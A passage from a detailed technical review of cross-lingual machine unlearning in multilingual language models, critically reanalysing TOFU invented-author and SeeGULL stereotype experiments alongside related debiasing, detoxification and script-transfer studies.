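General damage explains little of the transfer. In the other languages, answers about the retained authors kept about 90% of their original probability, even with the two harsher methods. The damage was greater in the source language. With the KL variant, the probability of these answers fell from 0.93 to 0.53 in Russian and from 0.96 to 0.55 in Indonesian, so unlearning two authors also removed much of the model's knowledge of the other 198.

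The KL penalty is meant to protect the model, but it increases both the forgetting and the damage, possibly because of the choice of reference model. In the original TOFU experiments, Maini and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep the model close to the version that had already learned about the fictional authors. The KL variant instead pulls the model towards the pretrained version, which had never learned about them in any language. That pull could weaken the answers about every author in all ten languages.

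Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues attribute NPO's low transfer to its smoother and more controlled training. But NPO also forgot less in the source language, so some of the difference between methods may come from how much each had forgotten after five passes through the forget set. A cleaner comparison would stop each method when its English score reached the same level, say 0.25, and then compare the French scores.

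The truth ratio suggests less forgetting in the source language itself. On the forget set, a higher value means more forgetting. Gradient difference in English raised it only from 0.48 to 0.51, against 0.67 in the retain-only model, although the probability of the original answers had fallen to 0.00. In Japanese the ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.56. The model had lost the wording it was trained on but still favoured the truth almost as much as before in English, and more than before in Japanese. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues treat low values as a sign of strong forgetting and write that, in most languages, the lowest value came from the model that had unlearned in that language. By the TOFU definition this would be a failure to forget. Their NPO results show the opposite pattern, with the truth ratio in every query language highest, or joint highest, in the model that had unlearned in that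 language.

The design probably also reduced transfer, because the model learned each fact separately in all ten languages. The low transfer therefore doesn't show that unlearning a fact in one language would leave it intact in others if the model had learned it in only one.

### Whether the stronger direction depends on the method

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues describe cross-lingual unlearning as "inherently asymmetric". Their main example is English and Russian. With the KL variant, unlearning in English left Russian with 0.38 of its original probability, while unlearning in Russian left English with 0.20. The table gives the same comparison for all three methods and for three other language pairs that the researchers discuss. Its figures come from rounded probabilities, so they can differ from the published ones by 0.01.

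| Unlearned in, then asked in | Gradient difference | KL variant | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Russian | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Russian, English | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Farsi, Arabic | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Arabic, Farsi | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| English, Indonesian | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Indonesian, English | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| English, French | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| French, English | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

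The gap between English and Russian nearly disappears with the other two methods. The gap between Farsi and Arabic is more consistent. Unlearning in Farsi had the stronger effect with all three methods, though the difference is modest. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues call the effect of Arabic on Farsi marginal, but in their example, which uses the KL variant, unlearning in Arabic removed more than half of the probability in Farsi.

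They say that unlearning in Indonesian affects English more than unlearning in English affects Indonesian, and they illustrate this with answers from models unlearned with NPO and with gradient difference. The averages for those two methods lean slightly the other way, and only the KL variant shows the asymmetry they describe. The example is also a poor one. The question is where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City, but a model that had forgotten everything about him could guess the country from his surname.

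The French example uses a better question, about an award. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the model still answered in French that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in French with the same method, it failed to answer correctly in either language. But over all 40 questions, unlearning in English lowered the French score more than unlearning in French lowered the English score. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also present the example as a lower-resource language affecting a higher-resource one, although they put both languages in class 5.

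In the rest of the grid, the difference between the two directions also depended on the method. Across the 45 pairs of languages, it averaged 0.05 with gradient difference, 0.10 with the KL variant and 0.02 with NPO. The largest difference with the KL variant was between English and Hebrew. Unlearning in English left Hebrew at 0.57, and unlearning in Hebrew left English at 0.28. With each of the other methods, the two directions for this pair were within 0.02 of each other. The largest difference with NPO was between English and Korean. Unlearning in English had the stronger effect with NPO, but unlearning in Korean had the stronger effect with the other two methods.

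Based on the rounded figures, the effect of unlearning was stronger in the same direction under all three methods in 16 of the 45 language pairs, although Hebrew and Japanese were almost tied under NPO. If a coin toss decided the direction for each method, about 11 pairs would match. Six of the 16 pairs include Hindi, and in all six, unlearning in Hindi affected the other language more than unlearning in that language affected Hindi. Part of this difference comes from the measure, since the ratio for Hindi can't be expected to fall much below 0.32, the level of the retain-only model.

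Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the direction and magnitude of transfer are consistent across methods. They compared the grids for each pair of methods and found correlations of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.77. But the correlations could be this high even if the asymmetries varied between methods. Two grids correlate strongly when the same cells are relatively low in both, whatever the overall level. All three methods agree on which languages are close, so in each grid forgetting transfers easily between English and French and between Japanese and Korean, and hardly at all from English to Hindi. An asymmetry is a small difference between two cells that are usually both high or both low, so it has little effect on the correlation.

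Asymmetry also varies with the model. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports it in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, with a different pattern and size in each. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) finds that the effect in one direction cannot be inferred from the effect in the other. Given these results and the differences between methods in the TOFU grids, it is risky to state a general rule such as "Russian affects English more than English affects Russian".

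### Side effects on ordinary text

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues measured how unlearning affected the model's general ability in each language by computing perplexity on 500 sentences per language from mC4, a collection of web text. The table gives the increase in perplexity for each source language, averaged over all ten languages.

| Source language | Resource class | Average rise in perplexity |
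|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.55 |
| French | 5 | 1.02 |
| Arabic | 5 | 1.14 |
| Japanese | 5 | 1.19 |
| Russian | 4 | 0.73 |
| Korean | 4 | 0.88 |
| Farsi | 4 | 1.44 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 0.82 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 3 | 1.25 |

The worst damage was sometimes outside the source language. Unlearning in English did the most damage in Indonesian, and unlearning in Hindi did the most damage in Farsi. The largest increase, 2.57, was in Farsi after unlearning in Farsi.

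Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning tends to be more stable in high-resource languages, and suggest that more training text gives a model sturdier internal representations. English fits this pattern, with the smallest increase of all, but the other languages don't. The average increase is 0.98 for class 5, 1.02 for class 4 and 0.98 for class 3, and unlearning in Indonesian did less damage than unlearning in French, Arabic or Japanese. English's advantage may come more from being the original language of TOFU, or from its place in the model's training, than from resources in general.

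### The link to distance between languages

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues disagree with Lu and Koehn's explanation from training data, and their results support them within limits. After unlearning with gradient difference in a class 5 language, the facts kept an average of 0.64 of their original probability in the other languages, compared with 0.62 for class 4 and 0.67 for class 3. Unlearning in English or French spread well to other languages, but unlearning in Arabic or Japanese, also in class 5, spread less well than unlearning in Indonesian. However, the comparison covers only the upper half of the scale. It includes no language with as little training data as Hausa or Armenian, where unlearning in English had little effect in the earlier experiment.

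They looked instead at how similar the languages are, using URIEL, a database that describes thousands of languages by their features. For grammar, each language has a list of ones and zeros, and each entry records whether the language has a feature, such as a particular word order. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, tried to work out how URIEL turns two such lists, $u$ and $v$, into a distance. The formula that best matched its published figures was

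$$d(u,v) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

The distance ranges from 0 for two languages with identical lists to 1 for two with no features in common. If each has ten features and they share five, the fraction is 0.5 and the distance is 0.67.

More of the forget-set probability tended to survive when the two languages were further apart in syntax. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.40, depending on the method. Squaring it shows that syntactic distance accounts for 12% to 16% of the variation.

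Hindi is the clearest case of unlearning spreading more between languages with similar grammar. With all three methods, unlearning in Hindi affected Japanese, Korean and Farsi most. Japanese and Korean are unrelated to Hindi and use different scripts, but like Hindi and Farsi they normally put the verb at the end of the sentence. English and Korean are the clearest exception. Their grammar is very different, yet unlearning in either one with gradient difference cut the other's forget-set probability by about 70%.

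Two other measures correlated more weakly with transfer, at 0.22 to 0.30 for what URIEL calls inventory distance and 0.12 to 0.17 for phonological distance. The inventory is the set of sounds that a language uses, as Toossi and colleagues explain, though Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues take the result as evidence that vocabulary matters. It is hard to see why sounds would matter to a model that handles only text. But languages with similar sounds are often related, or neighbours, and may resemble each other in ways that do affect the model. The correlation with syntactic distance could also reflect such resemblances. For example, none of the three distances covers the writing system, and Xiang and colleagues found in two model families that forgetting transferred more between languages that share a script and a language family.

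The p-values overstate how certain the link is. For syntactic distance, they were 0.0008 with the KL variant and 0.0001 with NPO, which are the values one gets by treating the 90 combinations as independent observations. They are not independent, because distance is the same in both directions, which leaves only 45 distinct distances. Each language also appears in 18 of the 90 combinations, so one unusual language, such as Hindi with its high scores throughout, can shift a fifth of the data. With the same correlations and 45 observations, the p-values would be about 0.02 and 0.007, and these still don't account for the same language appearing in many combinations.

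The usual remedy is a Mantel test, which keeps the two grids intact but shuffles the language names on one of them thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as high as the real one. Ten languages would be enough to run this test, but the sample would still be small.

Flaws in the distances could instead hide part of a real link. Toossi and colleagues found that URIEL apparently counts missing information as the absence of a feature, and they could not reproduce some of its distances by any method they tried. *URIEL+* (2024), an extended version of the database, gives distances that agree better with linguists' measures. Missing entries matter most for low-resource languages, so the ten languages in this experiment are probably less affected than most.

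### Translation and the small forget set

Google's translation service produced the nine non-English versions of TOFU. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues asked native speakers to check 100 samples in each language, drawn from TOFU and the stereotype questions. The checkers found the meaning accurate and suggested only small style changes. The sentences are short, which makes serious errors less likely.

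Translation can change an author's name even when it keeps the meaning of the question. In the French questions, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti becomes "Basil Mahfouz Al-Koweïtien", because the software translated his surname as if it were an ordinary word. In Indonesian he is "al-Kuwait". The model has to use the name to retrieve facts about an author, so it may retrieve them differently when the name changes. Some failures of transfer could come from this rather than from grammar or resources. Repeating the test with names corrected by hand in each script would show how large the effect is.

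The forget set is a larger problem. Every forget-set score rests on the same two authors and 40 questions, and Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues give one figure for each combination, with no range. Other work suggests that the range could be wide. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) repeated the two-author TOFU task in English on a small Llama model, changing only the random seed used in the initial training. With gradient ascent, results from single runs covered nearly the full possible range. *OFMU* (2025) instead varied the authors in the same task, using five random forget sets of ten authors each. Forget quality averaged 0.33 for gradient difference (standard deviation 0.06) and 0.38 for NPO (standard deviation 0.05). Scores should vary more between smaller sets. In *RULER* (2026), which tested unlearning on ten datasets, one measure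 had a standard deviation between forget sets of up to 0.112 for sets of 12 records or fewer, and at most 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more.

These figures come from other measures and models, so they don't give error bars for the ten-language grids, but they do suggest which results could hold if the experiment were repeated with other authors. The contrast between French at 0.24 and Hindi at 0.86 after unlearning in English is large, and French is lower with all three methods. A gap of 0.08 between the two directions for English and French could easily vanish or reverse.

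## Removing stereotypes in one language and testing the others

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also tried to remove national stereotypes from Aya-Expanse 8B. They used the same ten languages and two of the same methods as in their experiment with invented authors, but the effects spread much further between languages. Unlearning in English made the model choose fewer stereotyped answers in every language. However, the training rewarded the answer "Unknown", so the model may have learned to give that answer more often while keeping the stereotypes.

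### How stereotypes became multiple-choice questions

In *SeeGULL* (2023), Jha, Davani and colleagues collected stereotypes about identity groups from 178 countries. The collection is in English and pairs each identity with an attribute, such as being wealthy. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues turned the pairs into multiple-choice questions and translated them into the other nine languages, as they had done with TOFU.

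Their example begins "I know a person who is 'wealthy.' The person is:" and offers five options. South Korean is the stereotyped answer. Liberian, Cocos Island and Algerian are distractors, drawn at random from plausible answers elsewhere in the collection. The sensible choice is the last option, "Unknown", because wealth doesn't reveal a person's nationality.

SeeGULL has no retain set, so the researchers used "Unknown" as the answer to reinforce. In the notation used for the invented authors, the KL variant becomes

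$$\min \; -L(S_{\text{stereotype}}) + L(S_{\text{unknown}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $S_{\text{stereotype}}$ pairs each question with its stereotyped answer, and $S_{\text{unknown}}$ pairs the same question with "Unknown". The last term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's on TruthfulQA, a separate set of general questions. Without this term, the model tended to give neutral answers even to unrelated questions.

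The other method was NPO. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues give a formula for it that contains only the penalty on unwanted answers, and they do not say whether they added a reward for "Unknown". They trained for a single pass, with a quarter of the learning rate they had used for the invented authors. Before and after unlearning, they counted how often the model picked the stereotyped answer and how often it picked "Unknown".

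*Unlearning Geo-Cultural Stereotypes in Multilingual LLMs*, a smaller study with preliminary findings, used an adapted version of SeeGULL in English, French and Hindi. It covered Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse 8B.

### What unlearning changed

After unlearning in English, the model chose the stereotyped answer substantially less often in all ten languages. NPO produced similar trends. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues present the share of each answer in bar charts, without percentages in the text.

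They repeated the experiment with each of the other nine languages as the source. Unlearning often reduced stereotyped answers in other languages too, but the size of the reduction varied considerably. They attribute this variation to how similar the languages are, both in their linguistic features and in how the model represents them. They did not test this explanation by comparing the results with measured distances between languages, as they had for the invented authors.

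Some stereotypes can remain even when the share of stereotyped answers falls. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues note that removing a stereotype in English does not always eliminate it in Hindi. Their overall conclusion, that unlearning mostly affects the source language, fits some of the results for invented authors but not these results for stereotypes.

The researchers attribute the broad effect to representations that the languages share, and they cite the similar results from the two methods as evidence. But the same model presumably had shared representations when it unlearned the invented authors, and much less forgetting transferred to other languages in that case. The explanation is incomplete unless languages share stereotypes more than they share facts, or the training acted on something other than the stereotypes.

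### Why Japanese changed whatever the source language

Neutral answers increased substantially in Japanese in nearly all the experiments, whichever language the researchers used for unlearning. The researchers suggest that the model's representations of Japanese lie close to shared representations involved in stereotyping. Perplexity on ordinary Japanese web text also rose significantly for every source language. The researchers take this as a sign that unlearning changed the model's confidence and internal representations in Japanese.

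The rise in perplexity could equally mean that the training damaged the model's Japanese, since the model became worse at predicting a random sample of web sentences with no particular connection to stereotypes. That damage may explain some of the change in its answers. A model that no longer understood the questions and guessed at random would choose each of the five options 20% of the time. This would lower the share of stereotyped answers if it had started above 20%, and raise the share of "Unknown" if that had started below 20%. The distractors could help distinguish random guessing from a learned preference for "Unknown", because only random guessing would move their shares towards 20% as well.

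In the experiment with invented authors, forgetting reached Japanese slightly less than the average language. After unlearning in another language, the forget-set answers in Japanese kept on average 0.67 of their original probability with gradient difference, 0.51 with the KL variant and 0.92 with NPO, all slightly above the averages for the ten languages. Japanese had the largest rise in perplexity only when the source language was Japanese or Korean. These results do not suggest that Japanese is unusually close to what the languages share, so its sensitivity to every source language in the stereotype experiment seems to come from that experiment's training or questions.

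### Why the effect was broader than for invented facts

Both experiments used the same model and languages, so these cannot explain the difference in transfer. The experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Invented authors | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model learned the material | Fine-tuning in each of ten languages | Its original training |
| Answers reinforced during unlearning | Correct answers about other authors | "Unknown", for the same questions |
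| Length of unlearning | Five passes | One pass |
| Measure | Probability of the correct answer | Option that the model picks |
| Reference for complete forgetting | Retain-only model | None |

One explanation is that the model learned to choose "Unknown" when asked for a person's nationality, without changing what it associates with any country. That would have been enough, because "Unknown" was the rewarded answer to every question. When the researchers left out the KL term, the model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions, which shows that training can produce this kind of blanket response. The KL term discourages it on general questions, but the training includes no questions about nationality for which "Unknown" would be wrong.

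A general way of responding may also carry over to other languages more easily than the loss of a fact. To forget 40 separate answers about two authors across languages, the model has to change many associations, and each change has to affect how it retrieves that fact in Hindi or Japanese. The stereotype training pushes the model towards the same response on every question. If the model treats a Hindi question as the same type, it can give that response even if it stores the stereotype differently in Hindi.

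The NPO results fit this explanation. With the invented authors, forgetting under NPO hardly spread beyond the source language, but with stereotypes NPO produced trends similar to those of the KL variant. NPO does not reward "Unknown", but it could have taught the model to avoid nationalities in general, which would leave "Unknown" as the remaining answer. This could happen because the distractors come from answers to other questions, so a nationality that is harmless in one question may be penalised in another.

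Questions that do contain the answer would be a useful check. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, used such a test, MBBQ. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to choose between two people, so the right answer is "not enough information". Others supply it, so the right answer is one of the two people. A SeeGULL version might describe a wealthy person who grew up in Algeria and holds only an Algerian passport. If the model still chose "Unknown", it would have learned a habit of choosing that option. Researchers could also remove the "Unknown" option and see whether the model still preferred South Korean to the distractors.

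Another explanation is that the model's original training produced stereotypes shared across its languages. The model learned the invented facts during a short period of fine-tuning, from separate texts in ten languages. It learned the stereotypes from a much larger body of text, and may have combined examples from different languages into one association between a country and a trait. Unlearning in any language could then weaken that association in all of them. But training on a stereotype in many languages could also leave the model with several separate associations, which would make transfer harder.

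*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) provides some evidence against stereotypes being widely shared across languages. Kumar tested ten models, including Aya-Expanse 8B, on 362 English items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation of a text. The test measured which continuation each model gave a higher probability, and Kumar repeated it in seven other languages. Kumar also used a reworded English version to measure how much rewording alone changes the scores. The table gives averages over the ten models for the four translated languages that are also in the SeeGULL experiment.

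| Version | Stereotyped continuation more likely | Same choice as in the original English | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 63% | | |
| Reworded English | | 70% | 0.66 |
| French | 57% | 62% | 0.38 |
| Arabic | 56% | 59% | 0.18 |
| Hindi | 54% | 57% | 0.15 |
| Korean | 54% | 56% | 0.14 |

The slope is the share of the difference between two items in English that reappears in the other version, so a slope of 1 would mean all of it reappears. Two unrelated sets of choices would agree about half the time, so the 57% agreement between English and Hindi is weak. When Kumar reworded the Hindi items, the new scores correlated at 0.84 with the original Hindi scores. The models therefore had fairly stable preferences in Hindi, but these only loosely followed their preferences in English. Most of the items came from collections other than SeeGULL, so national stereotypes could still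 be more widely shared across languages than the stereotypes in these items.

The difference in measures may also explain some of the gap. Suppose that, in Hindi, the model gives the stereotyped answer a probability of 0.35 and "Unknown" 0.30, and that unlearning in English reverses the two figures. The model now picks "Unknown", so the multiple-choice test counts one fewer stereotyped answer and the unlearning appears to have worked. But the stereotyped answer has kept 86% of its original probability. The invented facts kept about as much in Hindi after unlearning in English with gradient difference, so by that experiment's measure the unlearning would appear to have failed.

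The SeeGULL experiment cannot separate these three explanations, and more than one may be right. The effect of the measure would be easiest to check, because researchers could record the probability of every option without training another model. They could isolate the role of the original training by teaching a model made-up stereotypes about made-up countries and then training it to answer "Unknown". If the change still reached all ten languages, the original training could not be the reason. They could also turn the questions about invented authors into multiple-choice questions and reward "Unknown" for the two authors to be forgotten. The model's answers about the remaining authors would show whether it had learned to answer "Unknown" about everyone.

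### Starting bias and translated stereotypes

Before unlearning, the model chose stereotyped answers more often in some languages than in others. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to judge how far unlearning carries over between languages. Where the share of stereotyped answers was low to begin with, it could fall by only a few percentage points.

*Bias Beyond English* (2025) tests English debiasing methods on XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, and divides each reduction by the starting score. This accounts for different starting levels, but it does not fully solve the problem for multiple-choice questions, because guessing among five options would produce the stereotyped answer 20% of the time. A language that started at 24% may have had hardly any stereotyping to remove, and most of the measured fall could come from the model answering "Unknown" more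 often.

A low starting score does not prove that a model is less biased. In Kumar's test, all ten models had a lower average score in each of the seven other languages than in English. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, Aya-Expanse 8B scored 0.526 in English and 0.511 in Hindi. But scores on individual items were as far from neutral in the other languages as in English, so preferences for and against the stereotypes could be cancelling out in the average. The drop was almost as large when Kumar kept only the faithful translations, so poor translation does not explain most of it.

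Even a faithful translation may describe a stereotype that speakers of the target language do not hold. Jha and colleagues found that people's stereotypes about groups in their own region differed from those prevalent in North America. In *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani and Dev (2024) argue that English collections and a limited number of translations miss many stereotypes found in other languages and places, so they built a new collection.

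This affects the SeeGULL results in two ways. First, if Hindi speakers do not associate wealth with South Koreans, the model may not do so in Hindi, and a drop in that answer would be weak evidence that unlearning removed a stereotype. Second, a stereotype common in Hindi but missing from the English collection could remain without affecting the score. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues call for benchmarks that reflect these cultural differences.

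*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) proposes comparing a model with the people it serves instead of with one standard for every country. In Korean, the AI model Claude linked gender with emotionality several times more strongly than Koreans did when describing themselves. The study suggests that debiasing developed mainly in English may not work in other languages, but it does not debias a model to test this.

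### Debiasing and detoxification in other studies

Researchers were testing whether safety training carries over between languages before they applied unlearning to stereotypes. Debiasing aims to reduce a model's preference for stereotypes, and detoxification aims to stop it from producing insults, threats and other abusive text, but neither necessarily removes information from the model.

In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) debiased the model mBERT in English, French, German or Dutch and then tested it in all four. They measured how often it preferred the more stereotyped of two sentences, with 50% as the ideal. The best method, SentenceDebias, removes directions in the model's internal representations that correspond to a bias. It reduced the distance from 50% by an average of 13%.

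Applying SentenceDebias in English gave mixed results. The distance from 50% fell from 9.3 to 6.6 points in German, from 17.7 to 15.1 in Dutch and from 11.1 to 10.0 in French, but rose from 6.1 to 7.8 in English. Reusens and colleagues attribute such rises to overcompensation, where the model starts preferring the less stereotyped sentence too often. The changes are also small for the size of the test. Each sample had 40 sentence pairs, so one pair could change a sample's score by 2.5 points, although averaging over three samples made the scores somewhat steadier. All four languages are European and three are Germanic, so the study can show less about languages as different as English and Japanese.

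Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, later studied the same four languages using Aya-Expanse, the model family in the SeeGULL experiment. They note that earlier attempts to debias a model's representations directly had limited effect across languages. They trained a separate network on translated TED talks to align the four languages' representations more closely. Debiasing in this common space worked better and transferred better between languages. The extra step should have made little difference if the original representations of a stereotype had already been fully shared, which is another reason to doubt that shared stereotypes alone explain the broad effect in the SeeGULL experiment.

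Training that changes a model's behaviour has transferred between languages more readily. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used direct preference optimization in English to make several multilingual models favour harmless continuations over toxic ones. The models also became less toxic in languages not included in the training. The study links this to neurons involved in toxic text in more than one language. Transfer was greater where the model's representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar. The study did not cover low-resource languages or analyse culture-specific toxicity.

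Neplenbroek and colleagues examined the side effects more closely. They trained Llama 3.1 Instruct, Gemma 2 9B and two Aya models on English data and tested them in up to 20 languages. For debiasing, they used either about 95,000 sentences written to counter biases or about 1,100 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For detoxification, they used either 95,000 non-toxic comments or 25,000 prompts, each with a pair of answers.

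| English training | Effect in other languages | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on sentences that counter bias | Less bias in nearly all cases | Less varied text, worse answers to general questions, more replies in the wrong language |
| Preference training against bias | Less bias on every test for the Aya models | Less fluent text in the Aya models |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | More toxicity | Worse answers, less varied text, more replies in the wrong language |
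| Preference training against toxicity | Less toxicity in all models | Less fluent text in the Aya models, more replies in the wrong language from Llama 3.1 |

In one case, Llama 3.1 stopped giving a toxic reply to a German prompt but also stopped replying in German. Such language switching doesn't explain all of the transfer, because Neplenbroek and colleagues scored toxicity only on text in the language of the prompt, and the Aya models became less toxic without switching languages more often. Since every successful transfer worsened at least one measure of language ability, the researchers recommend debiasing and detoxifying a model in the language in which people will use it.

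In English tests, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the sentences that counter bias mainly reduced age and gender bias, which were among the biases the training data covered. In the other languages, most other types of bias fell as well. This suggests that the training was less precise outside English, perhaps because it changed how the model answered such questions in general. The SeeGULL results could have a similar cause, since they do not show whether unlearning affected only the stereotypes in the training set.

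Neplenbroek and colleagues also looked for features of a language that predict transfer from English. Similarity in grammar, language family or geography did not correlate significantly with the reduction in bias or toxicity. Toxicity fell more in languages with more text on the web, with a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6 in strength for every model except the Aya models. This supports Lu and Koehn's emphasis on training data more than the link with syntax that Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found for invented facts. However, the model that unlearned the invented facts was also an Aya model, which weakens this comparison.

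## Separating the language of learning, of unlearning and of asking

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues taught their invented facts in all ten languages at once, so their results could not show whether the language of learning matters. Xiang and colleagues varied that language too. They taught a model about the TOFU authors in one language, trained it to forget two of them in the same language or another, and questioned it in each of five languages. Unlearning in English removed more than half of what Qwen2.5-7B had learned in Turkish, but nothing measurable of what it had learned in Chinese. They also compared the model's internal states before and after unlearning, and concluded that it had mostly stopped expressing the facts rather than lost them.

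### The five languages and the two models

The languages were English, German, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. Comparing them separates the effect of script from that of language family. German shares both the Latin alphabet and the Indo-European family with English. Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither.

Xiang and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma2-9B. Their main unlearning method was the refusal training described earlier, with five passes through the 40 questions about the two authors. They scored the models' written answers by meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

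Each unlearning run on Qwen was repeated with five randomly chosen forget sets, so these results have ranges, unlike those of the ten-language experiment. The ranges don't cover chance differences in how the model learned the facts, because every run started from the same fine-tuned model. The Gemma results come from a single run.

### Which scores are informative

After learning the facts in one language, Qwen scored between 82 and 99 when asked in that language and between 4 and 16 when asked in any other. The low scores can't fall much further, and small changes in them mean little because, with 40 questions, five points is about two answers.

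When a score starts low, a drop may also have little to do with the forgotten authors. After the model had learned in Turkish and unlearned in English, its English score fell from 11 to 1 on the forget set, but also from 11 to 4 on the retained authors. Most of the drop on the forget set was therefore a general loss of answers in English.

The table therefore includes only the cases in which Xiang and colleagues questioned the model in the same language they had used to teach it. Each cell gives the change in Qwen's forget-set score, in points, with a 95% confidence interval.

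| Taught and asked in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Chinese | Unlearned in German | Unlearned in Russian | Unlearned in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 ± 3 | −7 ± 9 | −17 ± 7 | −13 ± 6 | −16 ± 13 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 ± 7 | −77 ± 2 | +2 ± 6 | +2 ± 6 | +6 ± 5 |
| German | 90 | −41 ± 8 | −3 ± 3 | −86 ± 2 | −10 ± 2 | −8 ± 9 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 ± 3 | −6 ± 3 | −11 ± 3 | −90 ± 7 | −3 ± 1 |
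| Turkish | 99 | −55 ± 8 | −17 ± 6 | −29 ± 1 | −16 ± 4 | −95 ± 1 |

Unlearning always worked in the language in which it was done. In other languages, its effect ranged from a loss of 55 points to a slight gain. General damage to the model explains hardly any of this, because scores on retained authors fell by at most 2 points whenever the language of unlearning differed from the language of teaching and asking. The model also had not simply learned to refuse every question about an author, although such refusal might explain the broad effect in the stereotype experiment.

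### Script matters more than family

Xiang and colleagues conclude that sharing a script or a language family increases transfer between two languages, and that transfer is strongest when they share both. To test this, the next table shows the falls averaged over all combinations of different languages. It includes another version of Qwen that learned the facts in all five languages and scored at least 92 in each.

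| What the two languages share | Combinations | Qwen, taught in one language | Qwen, taught in all five | Gemma, taught in one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script and family | 2 | 29 | 42 | 67 |
| Script only | 4 | 27 | 35 | 58 |
| Family only | 4 | 11 | 17 | 26 |
| Neither | 10 | 4 | 11 | 12 |

The order is the same in all three columns. In Qwen, a shared script adds about 18 to 26 points and a shared language family adds about 2 to 7. Both effects are larger in Gemma, where script also matters more than family.

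Turkish gives the cleanest test of script, since it is unrelated to the other four languages. Qwen's scores on facts it had learned in Turkish fell by 55 points after unlearning in English and 29 in German, which share Turkish's script, but by only 17 in Chinese and 16 in Russian. Russian gives the best test of language family, because none of the other languages uses its alphabet. Scores on facts learned in Russian fell by 10 points after unlearning in English and 11 in German, which are related to Russian, compared with 6 in Chinese and 3 in Turkish.

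Xiang and colleagues base their case for an effect of language family on a different comparison, in which unlearning in English affects Russian more than Chinese. The gap is 10 points in the informative cells. But unlearning in Turkish, which is related to neither Russian nor Chinese, produces a gap of 9 points. The difference seems to arise mainly because facts learned in Chinese are harder to unlearn, whichever language is used for unlearning.

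Latin is also the only script that any two of the five languages share, so the apparent effect of script could come from anything else that English, German and Turkish have in common. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, avoided this problem by using Hindi, which people write both in its own script and in Latin letters. They trained models to forget facts using Hindi questions in one script and then asked the same questions in the other, always with answers in the native script. In their example, about an invented author's genre, unlearning with Latin letters cut the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in the native script. The language and the words were the same, so a change of script alone can affect whether a model appears to have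 forgotten.

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* reports a similar split after unlearning in English. Llama 3 passed the TOFU test of forgetting in Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Hindi written in its native script.

Script also affects how knowledge spreads between languages in the first place. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) compares questions asked in the script in which the knowledge originated with questions asked in another. After controlling for question difficulty and the model's reading ability, it finds no significant accuracy gap between languages that share a script, but 13% lower accuracy when the scripts differ. One cause is that models fail to match names across scripts. When the researchers put the original-language name at the start of the model's reasoning, the model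 answered cross-script questions much better.

Names could matter in the TOFU experiments for the same reason. An invented author's name is usually spelled much the same in English, German and Turkish, but is written in different characters in Russian or Chinese. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) similarly suggests that script affects a model through tokenization, the step that cuts text into the fragments a model reads.

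*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) concludes that script overlap is not a mechanism of transfer. Training a model in Arabic did not help Hebrew disproportionately, although both scripts run from right to left and mainly write consonants. However, Arabic and Hebrew use different letters, so a name still looks different in each. The result shows that similar kinds of script don't help, but having the same letters could still help.

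Xiang and colleagues also tested gradient ascent and NPO, apparently on Gemma again, since the starting scores are identical. The four groups came out in the same order with both methods. The gap between groups was narrower with gradient ascent, where scores fell by an average of 73 points for languages that share script and family and 49 points for those that share neither. They report no retain-set scores for these runs, so some of the larger falls could reflect general damage to the model.

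### English is a strong source but Chinese is not

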